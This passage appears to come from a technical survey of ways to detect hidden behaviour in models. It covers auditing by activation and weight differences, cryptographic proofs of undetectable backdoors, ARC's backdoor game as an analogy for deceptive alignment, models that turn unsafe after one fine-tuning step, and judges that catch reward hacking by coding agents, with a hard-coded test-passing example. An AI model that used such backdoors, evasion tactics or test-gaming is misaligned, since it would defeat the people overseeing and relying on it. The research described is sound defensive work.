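Haselhorst and colleagues tried to detect several kinds of hidden behaviour with one method. They fine-tuned a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed. The public model does not have to be the one the suspect model was trained from. Their tests included sandbagging, where a model scores below its true ability, and reward hacking, where a model cheats the tests that grade its work.

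The output is a ranking of 518 groups of prompts, with the most suspicious first. Haselhorst and colleagues score it on a scale where 1 means that the relevant groups are all at the top. For political censorship in Qwen2.5, the ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. For a backdoor that responded to enthusiasm for Harry Potter, it scored 0.78 against 0.18. (The first figure uses the distance between activations and the second uses their cosine. The cosine gave only 0.30 for censorship.)

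Most of the prompts came from a language model that had no information about the hidden behaviours, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. The test therefore shows that the method can rank related prompts highly when they are present, but not how often an auditor's own collection would contain them.

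An attacker could try to evade detection by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this suppressed the signal only when it also weakened the hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty on ordinary inputs and found that its effect on a backdoor depended on the behaviour. Backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8B models, which the training had damaged. Backdoors that removed refusals worked only about 9% of the time.

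#### Asking a model about its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They created 4,760 small weight changes, each making a model refer to a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these changes and tested it on the other 100 by asking each model what topic it had been trained on.

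The answers scored 4.76 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from each model's replies to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked with triggers absent from its training, scoring 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position. The auditor doesn't have to find the trigger but does have to run the suspect model, which *LoRAcles* avoids.

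Goel and colleagues also tested changes without a secret trigger. They fine-tuned models on invented news stories and trained a second describing adapter to give the headline behind the stories. The adapter did better than asking the model for a story and summarising the result. But an adapter trained on either the trigger task or the headline task was essentially useless for the other, so a defender would need training examples of the right kind of change to look for a hidden objective with this method.

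## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by inspection

Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor so well that no practical inspection of the weights will find it. These results apply to particular kinds of network and mostly rely on unproven but widely trusted assumptions. The proofs do not show that ordinary training hides anything. A defender who cannot find such a backdoor in advance can sometimes still block it by checking each input as it reaches the model.

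### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret *backdoor key*, which lets it turn a rejected application into an approved one by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can sell this service to applicants. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests because applications altered in this way almost never occur by chance.

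To define undetectability, compare models from the honest training procedure with models from the dishonest one. Let *A* be a test that takes a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*,

|Pr[*A*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*A*(clean) = 1]| is negligible

*Efficient* means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. *Negligible* means the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. The first probability is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and the second is its false-positive rate. If the two probabilities are almost equal, a test that flags 1% of clean models also flags about 1% of backdoored ones, and its AUC is about 0.5.

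The definition also covers trained detectors. Someone who knows both procedures can make thousands of labelled models and train a meta-classifier on them, but if the whole process is efficient, it counts as another test *A*, and a larger collection of examples would not help.

### When the inspector can only query the model

In the *black-box* case, the inspector can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights. Goldwasser's team showed how to use digital signatures to put a backdoor in any classifier that is undetectable here. Only the owner of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message in a reasonable time, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and behaves normally unless the signature is valid.

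The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the secret key, no efficient search can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider create new ones.

Someone with access to the weights also can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. This first proof therefore limits only detectors that run the model.

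### When the inspector has the weights

In the *white-box* case, the inspector has the complete model and its training data. The proofs for this case cover much simpler networks. One concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random from a normal distribution and trains only the output layer.

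The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from another distribution, which looks normal but has a regularity along one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(*t* + π) = −cos *t*, every hidden unit's output changes sign, which flips the classification.

The proof that nobody can detect this backdoor works by *reduction*. It shows that an efficient test for the backdoor would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and they build encryption on that belief. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, so the theorem holds only on that assumption.

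A second white-box proof covers one-hidden-layer networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. It assumes that it is hard to solve *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a few coordinates along which random data vary more than expected.

In both cases the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could specify the algorithm and the data, demand a proof that the company used them, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers or verify how the company generated them. That works if the bank is buying only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank is paying the company to decide how to train the model.

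The cosine backdoor has a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key.

### Deeper networks and language models

Goldwasser's team concluded that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. This conclusion is broader than the white-box proofs, which cover only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also note that the key to the cosine network gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find small changes that fool the network at least as well without it.

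Their own proof covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers don't magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor also works differently. The trainer can take any input and find a very different one to which the model gives nearly the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images.

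This backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, so even unlimited computation doesn't help the inspector much. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the share of backdoored models that any test catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 makes this limit 0.01. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no test could then catch more than 2% of backdoored models, and no test's AUC could exceed 0.51. But compressing only fourfold makes the limit 0.5, which does not rule out a useful detector. The proof needs a cryptographic assumption only to show that other people cannot find such pairs of inputs.

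*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box hiding to language models using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent programs was the original. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far from practical, and that even the clean models in this proof must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary language models contain none, so an operator could treat obfuscation as a reason to reject an upload. For image classifiers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) is an attempt to extend the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained networks with many layers.

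#### Attackers who can only poison the data

The proofs so far assume that the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. Many attackers can only add examples to the training data, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits what they can hide. The argument concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger:

1. The attacker labels a number of examples according to the rule and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the model now follows the rule.
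2. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

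This result gives limited help to an operator vetting uploads. The defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and finding the first trigger is usually the hard part. Kaneko also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Checking one input at a time

ARC replies that a defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance. Dynamic detection, by which ARC means judging each input as it arrives, has an advantage over static detection because the attacker has to reveal the trigger to use the backdoor.

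ARC's example is a defence that Goldwasser's team proposed, which averages the model's outputs over random changes to the input. Suppose the loan classifier outputs −1 for "reject" and 1 for "approve", and the key changes a rejected request for $20,000 into an approved one for $20,003. For each request, the bank computes the average output over all amounts within *σ* = $300. The two ranges, $19,700 to $20,300 and $19,703 to $20,303, overlap almost completely, so the averages can differ by at most 3/300, or 0.01, whatever the company did to the classifier. The original outputs differ by 2. If the classifier rejects nearly every amount in the range, both averages are close to −1. The bank can then use the average instead of the output, or flag the $20,003 request because its output and average disagree.

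In practice the bank would average over a few random changes, which takes little computation. The defence works without revealing whether the classifier has a backdoor, but its guarantee no longer holds if the key changes the amount by $600 or more, because the ranges then don't overlap. A larger *σ* covers larger changes but also blurs real differences between applicants, so the method requires the correct answer to vary smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows *σ* can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change. The method is also harder to apply to text, where changing one word can change the correct answer.

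### ARC's game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this kind of defence as a game. It uses a class of functions, all of which output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that source.
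3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input or *f*\* and the trigger, and must determine which.

The defender can examine the function in full. The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed *f*. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that differ on one input and use that input as the trigger. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

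#### A defender with unlimited computation

The first theorem says when defence is possible if computing time is no object. The answer depends on the class's *VC dimension*, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of 0s and 1s. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*))

where Θ(*dε*) means roughly a constant times *dε*. The defender therefore wins almost always if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

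The defender's winning strategy is to train many new functions, each on the suspect's outputs for a fresh set of about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs, and take a majority vote on the input in question. If the majority's output differs from the suspect's, the defender flags the input. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and *ε* is one in a million. Each new function learns from about 200,000 outputs, and the chance that any of those outputs shows the backdoored behaviour is at most 20%. Most of the new functions therefore imitate the original, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

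ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. If *d* is 7 billion, the same guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 7 trillion. A backdoor that affects one input in a million would not be covered, and random testing would usually miss it.

The strategy in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence. The converse does not hold in general, because they construct an artificial class with an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm.

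#### Decision trees and circuits

Decision trees are a simple class that a defender can protect. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a *leaf*, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender can work out what share of them reaches a leaf just by counting the checks on the way to it, since a leaf reached after *k* checks receives 2^−*k* of all inputs.

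Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and *ε* is 2^−40, about one in a trillion. The defender flags any input that needs 20 or more questions.

- In the original tree, each leaf at that depth receives at most one input in 2^20, or about a million. All 1,000 leaves together receive at most 0.1% of inputs, so false alarms are rare.
- On the trigger, the original tree reaches its answer after *j* questions and the backdoored tree after *k*. The two trees then disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those *j* + *k* questions, which is a share of at least 2^−(*j*+*k*). The rules of the game limit this share to 2^−40, so *j* + *k* must be at least 40.
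- The trigger is random, so *j* is almost always below 20. That makes *k* greater than 20, and the defender flags the trigger.

The defender's check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. The defender never runs the tree on any other input, and relies instead on how the tree reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*.

No efficient defender can protect the class of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, against backdoors, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. According to ARC, these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, changes the output for the trigger, and obfuscates the result. Even with both the circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can detect the backdoor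 only negligibly better than by guessing. So checking inputs as they arrive can also fail against an attacker who can write the function directly.

### Backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive models

ARC studies backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, but becomes uncooperative when it finds clues that training is over. In the analogy, the original function represents a cooperative model, the backdoored function represents a deceptive one, and the trigger represents an input containing such a clue.

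Deceptive and backdoored models both behave normally on almost everything a tester is likely to try. In a 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton motivated the work by saying that current alignment methods improve average behaviour but offer no good guarantee about the worst case. The condition that *ε* be small is also plausible for deception, because training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved often on training inputs.

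The main difference between a backdoor and deception that emerges from ordinary training is that someone plants the backdoor deliberately. It is easy to explain why a malicious person would do this, but much harder to show that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model without anyone intending it. Experiments with planted backdoors can show that hidden behaviour survives a safety measure, but they provide little evidence about how often such behaviour would arise unintentionally. A model trained to reason about whether it is in training is closer to the unintended case than one that responds to a fixed word, but its behaviour is still planted.

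ARC acknowledges the further flaw that chance picks the trigger in its game, while a deceptive model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. The voting defence relies on the trigger being random, because it works by drawing samples that avoid the trigger. Training new models on a deceptive model's outputs might produce deception again, for the same reasons it arose the first time. ARC thinks mechanistic defences are more likely to carry over, since they could look for the process by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training. But there are few examples of these defences beyond decision trees.

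ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuits in its proof. It still treats obfuscation as a possible problem, because researchers already find most trained networks very hard to interpret. Developers looking for deception can also observe the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. Someone who had the attacker's original key could easily defend even the obfuscated circuit.

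### Models that become harmful after one more training step

The signature proof shows that testing can miss a backdoor already in a model. Testing also cannot reliably show what a model will do after further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model can avoid every forbidden output on every input and then produce one after a single training step on harmless data. No black-box test can rule this out, even with unlimited queries.

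The reason is that different weights can give the same outputs but respond differently to training. Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. One version has weights of 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1, so both output 1 when *x* = 1. Now take one training step that tries to raise this output, with a step size of 0.1. The step increases each weight by 0.1 times the other weight:

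- The first version's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21.
- The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output rises to 11.01.

The proof uses matrices instead of single numbers, with values chosen so that the step produces a particular forbidden output. A model with more spare weights can contain more forbidden outputs hidden in this way.

Bakman's team also trained two language models to behave well before an update and badly after it. The table gives their safety scores on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where 1 means every response was safe. Each update was one training step on ordinary data. The team had prepared the fragile models for a particular set of 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

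| Data used for the update | Llama 3B, original | Llama 3B, fragile | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

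Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. The effect mostly carried over to similar data but nearly disappeared with mathematics problems. The researchers also could not produce it with steps a tenth as large.

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They note that their language models, unlike those in the proof, do not match a safe model on every input, so more thorough testing might expose them. But an attacker who knows a benchmark can include its questions in training to make sure the model passes.

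When a static detector is trained on labels from runs, a "harmless" label therefore applies only to the exact weights that the tester ran. Many people download a model to fine-tune it, and the label may not hold for the fine-tuned model. The proof still allows a detector to find the difference in the weights, since 10 and 0.1 are easy to tell from 1 and 1. However, adapter detectors that read only the product *BA*, as PEFTGuard does, would miss it, because the product is the same in both cases.

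Operators also can't rely on a little extra training to remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser's team proved that anyone can rewrite a network, making it modestly larger, so that its outputs stay the same and further gradient descent never changes it. A tester could train a copy of each model for a few steps and then test it again. Training on general instructions would have exposed both of Bakman's fragile models this way, but training on only the mathematics problems would probably have missed them.

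## Judging code written by AI without executing it

Code is convenient for studying detectors that read an AI system's recorded output, because running the code against tests gives a label that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of it. Models trained on these labels choose among candidate programs about as well as automatically written tests do, and combining them works better than using either alone. Language models detect cheating well in short programs but do much worse on large projects.

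### Training a verifier on test results

Most of this research uses software repair tasks. An AI agent receives a collection of code and a report of a bug in it, both from the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent's changes to the code form a *patch*, and hidden tests determine whether the patch fixes the bug. An *execution-free verifier* learns to predict the test result from text:

1. Run agents on many tasks and save each *trajectory*, the record of what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their output.
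2. Run the hidden tests on each patch and label the attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Fine-tune a language model to read the bug report, the trajectory and the patch, and to answer YES or NO.
4. For a new attempt, take the probabilities of the two answers and compute the score P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)].

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. As in the distillation of malware classifiers, only training requires runs. But a trajectory often includes the output of tests that the agent ran, so the verifier may use those results even though it runs no code itself.

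*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared such a verifier with one that runs tests. The paper's agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 human-checked repair tasks. The test-based verifier used each project's existing tests and new ones written by a second agent.

| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
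| Execution-free verifier | 42.8% |
| Test-based verifier | 43.7% |
| Both verifiers | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

The combined method keeps the *n* patches with the highest execution-free scores and ranks those by the number of tests they pass, using the scores to break ties. Suppose patch A passes 8 tests and scores 0.9, B passes 8 and scores 0.7, and C passes 9 but scores 0.1. Ranking by tests alone would put C first, but with *n* = 2 the method discards C and selects A.

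Combining the new tests with the execution-free verifier helps because they fail in different ways. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished between the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so there were many ties. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The execution-free verifier rarely produces ties, but it may be misled by the agent's account of its own work. In one failed attempt, its attention was highest on passages where the agent claimed to have reproduced the bug and handled unusual cases.

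When Jain's team trained a verifier on patches without trajectories, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The team took this as a sign that verifiers depend on the agent's stated thoughts. But trajectories also contain evidence such as test output, and losing that could explain part of the fall.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier with 30 billion weights on a larger collection. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best test-based verifier in the comparison reached 67.6%. Part of the improvement came from reading longer trajectories. A verifier limited to 32,000 tokens could read 12.5% of the trajectories in full, while one with a limit of 256,000 could read them all.

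SWE-RM's AUC on the same attempts was only 0.77, so a failed attempt scored above a successful one nearly a quarter of the time. A verifier like this can help choose among many attempts but still make many mistakes when accepting or rejecting a single program. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse even at choosing as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad patch with a high score.

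### When the tests are wrong

Faulty tests produce faulty labels. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 repair tasks that supplied some of SWE-RM's training data. Two language models examined every check in the tests that a fix has to pass. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting correct fixes, both models wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them.

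The models judged the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One test relied on a private function that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different design would fail. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the verdicts depend partly on the models' opinion of what is reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect tests without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the task didn't specify the detail the test required.

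Wrong patches can also pass tests. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong, and the audit left another 37.3% unresolved. Zhang's team counted a patch as wrong only if both models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. If a verifier predicted these test results perfectly, at least a quarter of the patches it approved would therefore be wrong. All the patches came from one model with 9 billion weights, so the share may differ for stronger models.

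"Fail" labels are least reliable on the tasks that look hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the 9-billion-weight model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirements to the bug reports, the model solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts.

SWE-bench Verified has similar faults, although people had screened it. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that found that the tests reject valid solutions in most of the tasks that models often fail. They also cite a study in which stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests. SWE-RM's AUC therefore partly reflects errors in the tests, just as a malware detector's score partly reflects errors in its labels.

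### Passing the tests without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the person who set the task did not intend. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the prime numbers up to *n*, and the model can see two tests, which expect 4 for *n* = 10 and 25 for *n* = 100. This program passes both:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 10: return 4
    if n == 100: return 25
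    return 0
```

A *held-out test*, which the model can't see, might use *n* = 200. The table compares this program with three others.

| Program | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 200 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 4 | 25 | 46 |
| Fixed answers, as above | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| Checks only whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides a larger number | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| Correct method, plus a line that returns 0 for *n* = 150 | 4 | 25 | 46 |

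Either reading the code or running it will catch the fixed answers. The third program looks plausible, but it counts 121 (11 × 11) and three other numbers as primes, an error that the held-out test exposes. The fourth passes every test, so only someone who reads the code will notice the extra line. A failed test shows that the third program is wrong, but not whether the model took a deliberate shortcut or made an honest mistake.

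### Comparing judges with held-out tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared held-out tests with language-model judges on 154 difficult programming-contest problems. They hid 30% of each problem's tests from the agents, up to a maximum of ten. The judges read each problem and the final program. People reviewed the programs that any method flagged.

The table shows the judges' errors on programs by Codex and Claude Code, two commercial coding agents. It leaves out nine ambiguous problems whose tests rejected some valid answers.

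| Judge | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 |

These figures rest on very few cases. Gabor and colleagues count 12 instances of reward hacking in 308 programs, only four of them on the clearly specified problems, according to their breakdown by agent. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 had two misses and two false alarms. The researchers also did not review every unflagged program, so they may have missed some cheating.

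Held-out tests were less precise. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Reviewers classified seven as reward hacking, three as shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three shortcuts by Claude Code also passed every held-out test, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded answers for so few tests that its program failed even the visible ones. Checking only passing programs for cheating would miss these cases.

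*Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as reward hacking only if a judge finds values copied from the visible tests, or fixed answers that would not work more generally. It does not treat a failed hidden test as sufficient evidence.

Held-out tests are more useful for large programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. The researchers define the *reward hacking gap* as

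Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_held-out

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. Two programs show what the gap can mean:

- For a C compiler, an agent wrote 2,900 lines that looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The automated search had already produced a genuine compiler, but preferred the lookup table because the genuine one passed only 53% of the visible tests.
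- For a database, an agent wrote separate code for each type of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the parts did not work together.

A reader could recognise the compiler's lookup table at once. The database is harder to judge by reading because each part looks reasonable and the fault lies in how the parts interact. Zhao and colleagues accept that this agent was not deliberately cheating, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The gap they measured is therefore a better measure of how far visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat.

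### Larger tasks and newer models

Judges that catch most cheating on contest problems can miss much of it in larger projects. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered tests to contradict the task, so any program that passed must have cheated. Judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating in 193 records from contest problems. In 2,371 records from SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files, the same judges caught only 42% to 50%. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because most of the flagged records that were checked from unaltered tasks also contained cheating.

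Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on 517 conversations between users and coding agents, 249 of them harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them. The paper scored each judge by its average F1 across hacked and harmless conversations. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. A coin toss would score about 50% on the full collection. A judge can score lower than that by flagging very little, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

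The judges were better at spotting altered tests than at spotting hacks that depended on the purpose of the work. They often excused a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted it or the agent had been open about it. They also tended to treat very poor solutions as ordinary bad engineering.

More recent evidence comes from Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*. They collected 3,632 records of cheating and 2,352 of legitimate work by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and varied what a judge could read. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives these results for their data:

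| What the judge could read | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt to cheat, reasoning and actions | 0.968 | 82% |
| Reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.917 | 44% |

The result in the first row is better than a judge could achieve in practice, because the prompt shows that someone asked the agent to cheat. Removing the reasoning as well as the prompt lowered the AUC only slightly further, but the judge then caught fewer than half of the hacks. A small classifier trained on records with reasoning did much worse on actions alone, with an AUC of 0.62. It had learned to rely on the reasoning, and a classifier trained on actions might do better.

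Using two judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then collected human labels for 31 runs, mostly difficult ones. The two judges agreed on 23 of the runs with clear human labels, but their verdict matched the human one on only 18 of those.

Judges also reject good code when asked whether a program is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three sets of short programs. The models rejected much of the correct code, and asking for explanations or suggested fixes generally made this worse.

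### Training a model against a judge

A judge's accuracy on existing programs can be a poor guide to how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole in the tests. They had a much larger model read each answer, and lowered the reward when it detected cheating. The small model still learned to cheat in most runs.

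The researchers compared this judge with artificial judges that had access to the correct verdicts but gave some wrong ones at random. Artificial judges that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real judges that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real judge makes consistent mistakes, so training can reinforce the kinds of answer it wrongly accepts, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn. With the artificial judge that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

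Shum and colleagues found a similar problem with verifiers that score correctness. Two early verifiers improved the choice among attempts by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095. Training went smoothly when the verifier with the higher AUC supplied the reward, but collapsed when the other did. The verifier with the lower AUC was also poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its scores did not match the actual chance of success. For example, such a verifier might give a score of 0.9 to attempts that succeed only 60% of the time.

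The best results came from combining SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, with the test result. A finished program earned 1 plus the score if it passed the tests and the score alone if it failed, so a failing program could never earn more than a passing one. But a program that passes the tests by cheating still earns at least 1, so the combined reward limits the harm from SWE-RM's errors more than the harm from faulty tests. A model trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone.

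## When a static detector works on systems it has not seen

A detector can score perfectly on new items from its own collection and still fail on a new base model, an unfamiliar attack or next year's files. In the cases so far, static detectors have carried over best under four conditions:

- The feature depends on the harmful function, not on how somebody made the item. Ransomware has to rewrite its victim's documents, but it doesn't need any particular packer.
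- The signal is larger than the ordinary variation among harmless items. In 7B adapters, differences between random seeds hid the effect of poisoning.
- New items resemble the training items. Android apps change quickly, and detectors trained on apps from 2014 missed much of the malware of the next two years.
- Hiding the feature costs the attacker something, such as a less reliable backdoor.

The table applies these conditions to each kind of detector.

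| Case | Depends on the harm | Exceeds ordinary variation | New items resemble old ones | Costly to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, file features | Partly, because many features describe packing or metadata | Yes for known families | Less each year, as new families appear | No, because adding unused content is free |
| Function names in pickle files | Mostly, because an attack has to call some function | Not for `getattr`, which harmless models also call | Only while attackers use functions on the list | No, because many little-known packages will do |
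| Agent skills | Partly, because some scanners flag broad authority | Unclear, because scanners rarely agree | Unknown | No, because a skill can contain text aimed at the scanner |
| Image-classifier weights | Unclear, because the trace may come from the training method | Yes in most TrojAI rounds | Not when triggers or architectures are new | Not for raw weights, because reordering units is free |
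| Adapter weights | Partly, because the strongest pattern sometimes reveals the response | Yes at 1.5B but not at 7B, for single statistics | Only within one base model | Somewhat, because evasion weakens many backdoors |
| Whole-model weights | Unclear, because harmless training also leaves large changes | Unclear without clean models to compare | Only if the base model is public | Somewhat, because reordering units is conspicuous |
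| AI-written code | Yes for copied answers, less so for faults between parts | Yes in short programs | Less in large projects | No, because models in training learned to get past judges |

No row meets all four conditions. For whole models, the best results come from both reading the suspect model's weights and running it, as WeightWatch does. *Watch the Weights* reports that WeightWatch also detected a median of 91% of questions about content a model had been fine-tuned to forget.

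A feature is usually harder to hide when the attack can't work without it, because the attacker has to weaken the attack to hide the feature. If the feature only accompanies the attack, the attacker may lose nothing by hiding it.

### A limit on the error for new systems

*Domain adaptation* is the study of how well a rule learned from one population works on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any detector *h*

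*e*_new(*h*) ≤ *e*_old(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

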